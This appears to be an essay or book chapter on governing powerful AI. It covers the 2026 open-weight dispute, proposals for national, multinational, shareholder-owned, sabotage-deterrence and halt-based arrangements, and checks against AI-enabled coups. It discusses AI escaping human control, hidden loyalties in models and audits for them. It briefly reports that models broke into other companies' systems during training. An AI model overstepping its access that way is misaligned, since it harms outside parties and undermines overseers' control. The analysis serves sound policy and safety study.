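Advocates of restriction often point out that the holders of an AI can release it later, but nobody can recall it once it is out. If we don't know whether release is safe, waiting seems to keep both options available. This is a strong argument for waiting a short time. It gets weaker the longer the holders wait, because they could entrench themselves and then refuse to share.

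Suppose that releasing a system today would carry a 10 percent risk of permanent catastrophe. Waiting one year would reduce that risk to 7 percent, waiting two years to 5 percent and waiting three years to 4 percent. But suppose each year of waiting also adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance that the system's holders become permanent rulers. If both disasters are equally bad, the holders should release the system after two years, because a third year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only one point and increase the risk of permanent rule by 1.5.

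In practice, nobody will know these numbers. The holders will have the best information because they can see how dangerous their system is, but they also have an interest in continuing to find reasons to wait. Developers who want to release a system have the opposite bias, especially if they make money from it.

Companies can avoid some of the danger of releasing a model's weights by letting people use the model over the internet instead. Millions of people then get most of the benefit, and the company can cut off anyone who misuses the model or withdraw it if it proves unsafe. But only the company and whoever can give it orders can reverse the decision to offer the model, as users of Claude Fable 5 discovered in June.

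### The open-weight dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It noted that developers of closed models stand to benefit if governments scrutinise open ones more closely.

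Two days later, 25 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter defending open weights. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, according to Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. OpenAI also signed, although it had recently been warning about the risks. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open models in the name of safety. He thought it was reasonable to fear such restrictions after what had happened to Fable 5.

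Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of the weights they release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models. It also calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure", because they can be stolen and can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. Recent events support the last point. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. But the fact that closed models can be dangerous too doesn't make open ones safe.

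Anthropic didn't sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In a statement of Anthropic's position, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants governments to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

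Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the opposite, because someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He wants tests to settle such questions before models are released. Tests would settle only part of the dispute, because they can show whether a model helps people make a virus but not how quickly a country would vaccinate everyone.

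Amodei's greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He says this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open, and that the worst model might be one that China's army kept secret. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sells models to the American government and military. It concludes that Anthropic objects to the wrong state having powerful AI, which may be good American policy but "is not a safety argument". This seems unfair to Amodei's separate concern about biological attacks, but it does identify an assumption behind his chip policy, that the United States would be a safer holder of dominant AI than China. People in other countries might want more than an assurance that this is true.

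On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

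OpenAI could agree with both letters because one is mainly about letting businesses adapt and run existing models, and the other is about slowing the most advanced ones. In an opinion piece, Scott sees this as the problem. He expects AI to spread throughout society while a few companies keep the most advanced systems and help write the rules for them. Widely available AI would then do little to check those companies' power, because their own AI would always be better.

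In an August interview, Altman said he was worried that AI could escape human control, but also that fear of this could lead to control by a few. *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he described frightened people who want to protect the world and conclude that "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Altman was paraphrasing a view he rejects, and Wheatley took it as a reference to Amodei. The warning is reasonable, since somebody who sincerely believes that only they can prevent a catastrophe can justify almost anything. But OpenAI also keeps its most powerful models closed, so Altman is one of the few people he is warning about.

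So far the American government has been stricter with closed models than with open ones. Under the framework that the White House showed AI companies on 4 August, developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing before release, Xinhua reports. The framework exempts American open-weight models, though officials could include them later if they became much more capable. The exemption looks backwards, because a company can withdraw a closed model if the tests miss something but can't recall open weights. It makes more sense while open models are several months behind, since tests of the leading closed models show roughly what open ones will soon be able to do.

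*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the United States had limited government purchases of Chinese models but had not banned the models outright. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make building its own safer open models a national priority, because most capable open models are now Chinese.

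An American ban wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so a lot depends on Beijing. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security. Webster thinks they haven't yet decided how to balance the two for open models, though some observers took the speech to mean that they had.

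## Arrangements for limiting both spread and concentrated power

Any plan for restricting powerful AI must specify what stays restricted and who can overrule the people in charge of the AI. The simplest plan is to merge a country's leading AI companies into one project, much as the President does in *AI 2027*. This puts the best AI in one place and makes one government responsible for it.

### One national project or several

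Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what the United States and its allies would gain from merging their AGI projects into one. American companies would stop racing one another, thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the project would probably get the government's best protection.

Neither benefit is certain. China might merge its own companies in response, and it would try harder to steal the weights of such an important project. Pooling everyone's chips could lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy could shorten it. Officials who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause when a pause would be most useful. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to seem responsible.

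It is much clearer that a single project would concentrate power. A company with competitors has to sell good models or lose its customers, so outsiders get access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best models to itself, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect a hidden loyalty in them. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and limiting its right to lobby or buy media companies. But the project could ignore those rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its models to survive.

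Forethought guesses that centralising would do more harm than good, partly because it thinks misalignment has less than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe, though it calls the guess very uncertain. Suppose centralising would cut the risk from misalignment by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the chance of dictatorship. It would then lower a 10 percent risk by only 2 points, which isn't worth the added chance of dictatorship, but it would lower a 50 percent risk by 10 points.

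If several companies remain, the government can still try to stop one from getting too far ahead. Forethought suggests, for example, making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one, where better algorithms count as extra computing power. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and training runs don't grow, a factor of ten is about 15 months of progress. The leading companies' public models are less than two months apart, so the rule would make little difference today. It would limit a runaway lead, but only if it became law before any company had one. Each sale would also give more people a chance to leak the weights.

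In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) reject both a national project and lightly regulated companies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control by default. They rate a national project as low risk for misuse but high risk for loss of control, war and harmful lock-in. They rate lightly regulated companies as high risk for loss of control and misuse, because they expect somebody to release highly capable models openly.

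### Sharing control among countries

A project run by several countries could keep AI from spreading without leaving one government in charge. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone but wanted partners, mainly to win goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War. It passed the necessary law in August 1962 and signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia two years later. By 1969 Intelsat covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

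Countries' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percent from other members. The Europeans accepted this because the agreements were temporary and they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. They did get better terms in the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent.

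Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or choosing the AI's values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

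Physical safeguards would support these rules. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six founders had to agree before anyone could use the model.

Major decisions need the support of six founders, so any four could block one, even though the eight allies would together own only 15 percent of the shares. Without this requirement, the allies would have much less protection. Up to 23 percent of the shares are for sale to newcomers, including companies, which can't vote. If companies bought all of these and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, just over the two-thirds majority required. The plain-English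 treaty attached to the proposal mentions the two-thirds majority but omits the founders' separate vote. The omission is easy to fix, and the note is presented as work in progress, but the allies would want to read the final text carefully.

It is harder to see what would stop the United States from taking over once the project had built AGI. The founders would have to unlock the weights to run the model, and half of the machines would be on American soil. The allies' shutdown switches are meant to guard against this, but they would help only if the United States couldn't first disable the ones on its own territory. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. The satellite precedent doesn't help much here because everyone in the 1960s expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was promising to give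 up influence it expected to lose anyway. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make such a promise.

To keep AI from spreading, members would agree not to train models outside the project using more than 10^27 operations unless they had permission. This limit already looks too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than a tenth of that, so a company could build something similar without permission. The project could lower the limit, but it would still have to deal with countries that hadn't joined. Forethought proposes giving those that stop frontier training a share of the profits and cutting the others off from trade in AI. If China refused, it would have a grievance and could build a rival project.

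### Letting everyone buy a share

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments all over the world can buy shares in them, and any state would find it hard to confiscate them. Bostrom doubts that governments could set up a new international organisation in time. He considers it an advantage that today's arrangements already roughly resemble his model, because countries have long experience of enforcing property rights but none of running an AGI treaty. He offers the model for comparison with others and doesn't claim to be highly confident in it.

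Wide ownership is supposed to give powerful people a personal reason to protect the company. A Chinese investment fund that owned part of an American AI company would share in its success, so it might put less pressure on its own government to race. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might own up to 20 percent. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. The American government could still regulate the company, block unsafe products and even stop it from developing more advanced models.

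Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares the two by their Gini coefficients, which are 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. Even if all Americans benefited equally from a national project, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 96 percent of humanity would get nothing. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership today, which is still extremely unequal, but taxes on the profits would spread the benefits further.

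An equal share of profits doesn't always come with an equal share of control, though. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. If 1 percent of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. He says that votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders like to keep control and investors often let them.

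Open investment does little by itself to keep AI from spreading, which depends on the host government's rules. The company's independence also depends on that government's restraint. Legal protections deter confiscation, but a president who thought a company was about to build a decisive weapon would probably confiscate it anyway. Governments can also deny foreigners access without confiscating anything. The export-control order of June 2026 restricted access to Claude Fable 5 by nationality, and owning shares in Anthropic wouldn't have gotten a foreign user access.

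### Threatening sabotage

Rival states could also restrain each other without sharing anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, by destroying data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. The rest of the strategy is to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and to stay competitive enough not to depend on a rival's goodwill.

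The threat would check whoever is ahead without requiring trust or a treaty. But Barnett and Scher point out that it requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out, yet insecure enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a state might as well go ahead with its project. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could get far enough ahead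 to justify such attacks, since the two countries are probably only months apart.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can be useful even if a determined state carries on. Sabotage would slow that state down, and protecting its data centres would divert money from its research. They also deny that MAIM creates the danger of war, because states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence in any case. They think it is better to agree beforehand on warnings, inspections and escalation steps. They expect that fully automated research could widen the gap of a few months very quickly.

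They also see that kind of research as the clearest line a state mustn't cross. In their view, if a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation of AI without people, rivals would be justified in stopping it. But rivals would first have to detect it. Even METR, which saw internal evidence from Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have to make a similar judgment about a company that was trying to hide the speedup.

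AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how such judgements could go wrong. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but aerial photographs don't reveal a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 apparently surprised American officials. A state might miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance. Spies with enough access to monitor a project could also steal from it.

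False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of crossing the line in a given year. Intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real crossings and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be real. Sabotaging a training run over a false alarm might be forgivable, but bombing a city's data centre wouldn't be. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, missiles might be the only threat left. It also expects deterrence to slow AI down rather than stop it for good.

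Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack wouldn't work. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on being able to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

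Protecting data centres seems better if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, because no single moment would then be worth a war. But if research suddenly accelerated, rivals would have no way to stop a project that was about to overpower them or escape its makers' control. The faster progress of 2026 makes gradual arrival a less safe assumption, though it hasn't refuted it.

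### An international halt

Everyone could also agree to stop before anybody builds superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powerful states might join later. The two countries would also press nearly every other country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

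The draft has strict limits on training.

| Size of training run | Rule | Rough cost in rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Under $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited | Over $1.4 million |

The costs assume, as before, that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The agreement would have made DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, illegal. It would let people keep using existing models and would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

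Anybody with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would take about five years to reach the prohibited level of computation, so small groups could do little in secret. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spies and informers, and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the machines.

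Limits on chips alone would fail if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 after about four years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

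The halt would last until, for example, researchers had been solving alignment problems for several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. That might take decades. As long as the halt holds, *P* in the leader's race against time becomes so long that the speed of alignment research hardly matters.

The agreement might not hold. A state could break it secretly or openly, and existing chips would let that state build up quickly. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain could make a breach take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so that people could go on safely using existing AI. The council could impose sanctions and ultimately disrupt the project, so the halt, like MAIM, relies partly on threats of sabotage. Its advantage over MAIM is that inspectors and agreed limits would make violations clearer.

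The draft may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote it for a world where nobody had yet trained AI that could substantially automate AI research. They say that if such AI exists, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. If METR is right that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, such AI is close or already exists. Open-weight models make it harder to control how people run AI, because nobody could find every copy.

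An agency that tracks chips and researchers could become oppressive. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. The comparison is fair, but the agreement would give two governments great influence over everybody's technology. To keep the agreement flexible, Scher and colleagues also want only a few parties to be able to change it. People in India or Brazil would have little say. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, rate its risk of harmful lock-in as medium, though they rate its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low.

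### Checks on the people inside

A few insiders could end up controlling a national project, an international one or a company. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for a coup, and ways to make sure the AI and its developers follow them.

One safeguard is to give several branches of government the same AI. If only a president's staff had the best model, they could out-plan everyone who was supposed to supervise them. A legislature with equal access could ask the AI what an emergency decree would permit, or have it read every contract the project had signed. For this to work, the president must not be able to read the legislature's questions, switch off its access or give it a worse version of the model.

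Auditors can look for hidden loyalties, but they need to be independent. If one audit has a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, four fully independent audits have a 94 percent chance, but four that rely on the developer's own inspection tools might do little better than one. Auditors also need to examine the older models that helped build the new one, and check that the army runs the same model they approved.

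Published rules let outsiders see how an AI is supposed to behave and complain if it behaves differently. Forethought would treat setting limits on these rules as a major decision that requires a supermajority. One such limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Companies currently write the rules for their own models and can change them at any time.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that attempts to seize power have historically needed "many human hands" and asks Claude to be one of the hands that refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether those who hold it gained it fairly, can be held to account and act openly. Claude should also give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. It may refuse to help, as a conscientious objector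 would, but it shouldn't deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

That is a cautious kind of value alignment. A Claude model that followed it would refuse to help with a coup but would not try to stop one, so it would protect the public only if the plotters had no other AI. The constitution covers the general-access models, so it is unclear what a specialised military model would do.

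OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: "faithfulness to human intent", harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, so the Model Spec is closer to intent alignment than the constitution is. Under the Model Spec, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The human agency value gives a model some reason to refuse to help a ruler cancel an election, but this protection depends on those boundaries and on how well training instils them.

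### How far practice has got

The main test of who sets the boundaries has been a court case. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

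The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Pentagon's concern is understandable, since an army can't rely on a weapon that its manufacturer might restrain during a war. But the same ability lets a company train an AI to refuse an illegal order. If governments buy only models without such limits, their militaries will lack AI that refuses to help with a coup, even though that is where it matters most.

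The courts have sided with the government only in part. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither outcome would be fully satisfactory, because either a private company would set limits for an elected government or the government would set its own. A law that bound both would be better.

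A voluntary pledge, like the one signed at the White House in September 2026, is weaker than a treaty, which inspectors could enforce. After a summit that month, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. A working channel could prevent some of the false alarms that would make threats of sabotage dangerous.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but didn't describe any, and that the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement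 released after the talks mentioned this. The talks could become the first of the confidence-building measures that MIRI's draft begins with, but the two governments haven't announced any inspections or limits on training.

### Matching the arrangement to the order of events

If developers align AI before it spreads, the main danger comes from the people who control it. Arrangements that divide control are then most useful, and a long halt would mostly delay the benefits. Threats of sabotage could even do harm, because a rival can't easily tell an aligned project from an unaligned one and would fear domination by either.

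If capabilities spread before AI is aligned, the options depend on how far they have spread. While only a few states and companies can build dangerous AI, a halt or a threat of sabotage could give alignment time to catch up. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, neither measure can recover them. A halt could still prevent a stronger successor, but people would have to defend themselves against the copies already in circulation. The table compares the main proposals.

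| Proposal | What it keeps from spreading | Who checks the holders | If alignment comes first | If capabilities spread first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The best models | Its own government, which may be part of the problem | Suitable only with strong internal checks | Poor, because others already have the capability |
| Several regulated companies | Whatever regulators make them withhold | Competitors, customers and regulators | Good, if no company gets far ahead | Depends on how quickly people can build defences |
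| Intelsat for AGI | Large training runs outside the project | Founding countries, any four of which can block major decisions | Good, if the United States can't simply take over | Weak unless China joins |
| Open global investment | Little, without separate regulation | Shareholders and the host government | Good for sharing profits, less so for sharing control | Little help |
| Threatened sabotage | Superintelligence | Rival states | Poor, because rivals may attack an aligned project | Useful while training needs large, visible data centres |
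| International halt | Large training runs and the research behind them | The United States and China, mostly each other | Costly, but allows time to agree on who will hold the AI | Best suited, if inspectors can still find the chips |
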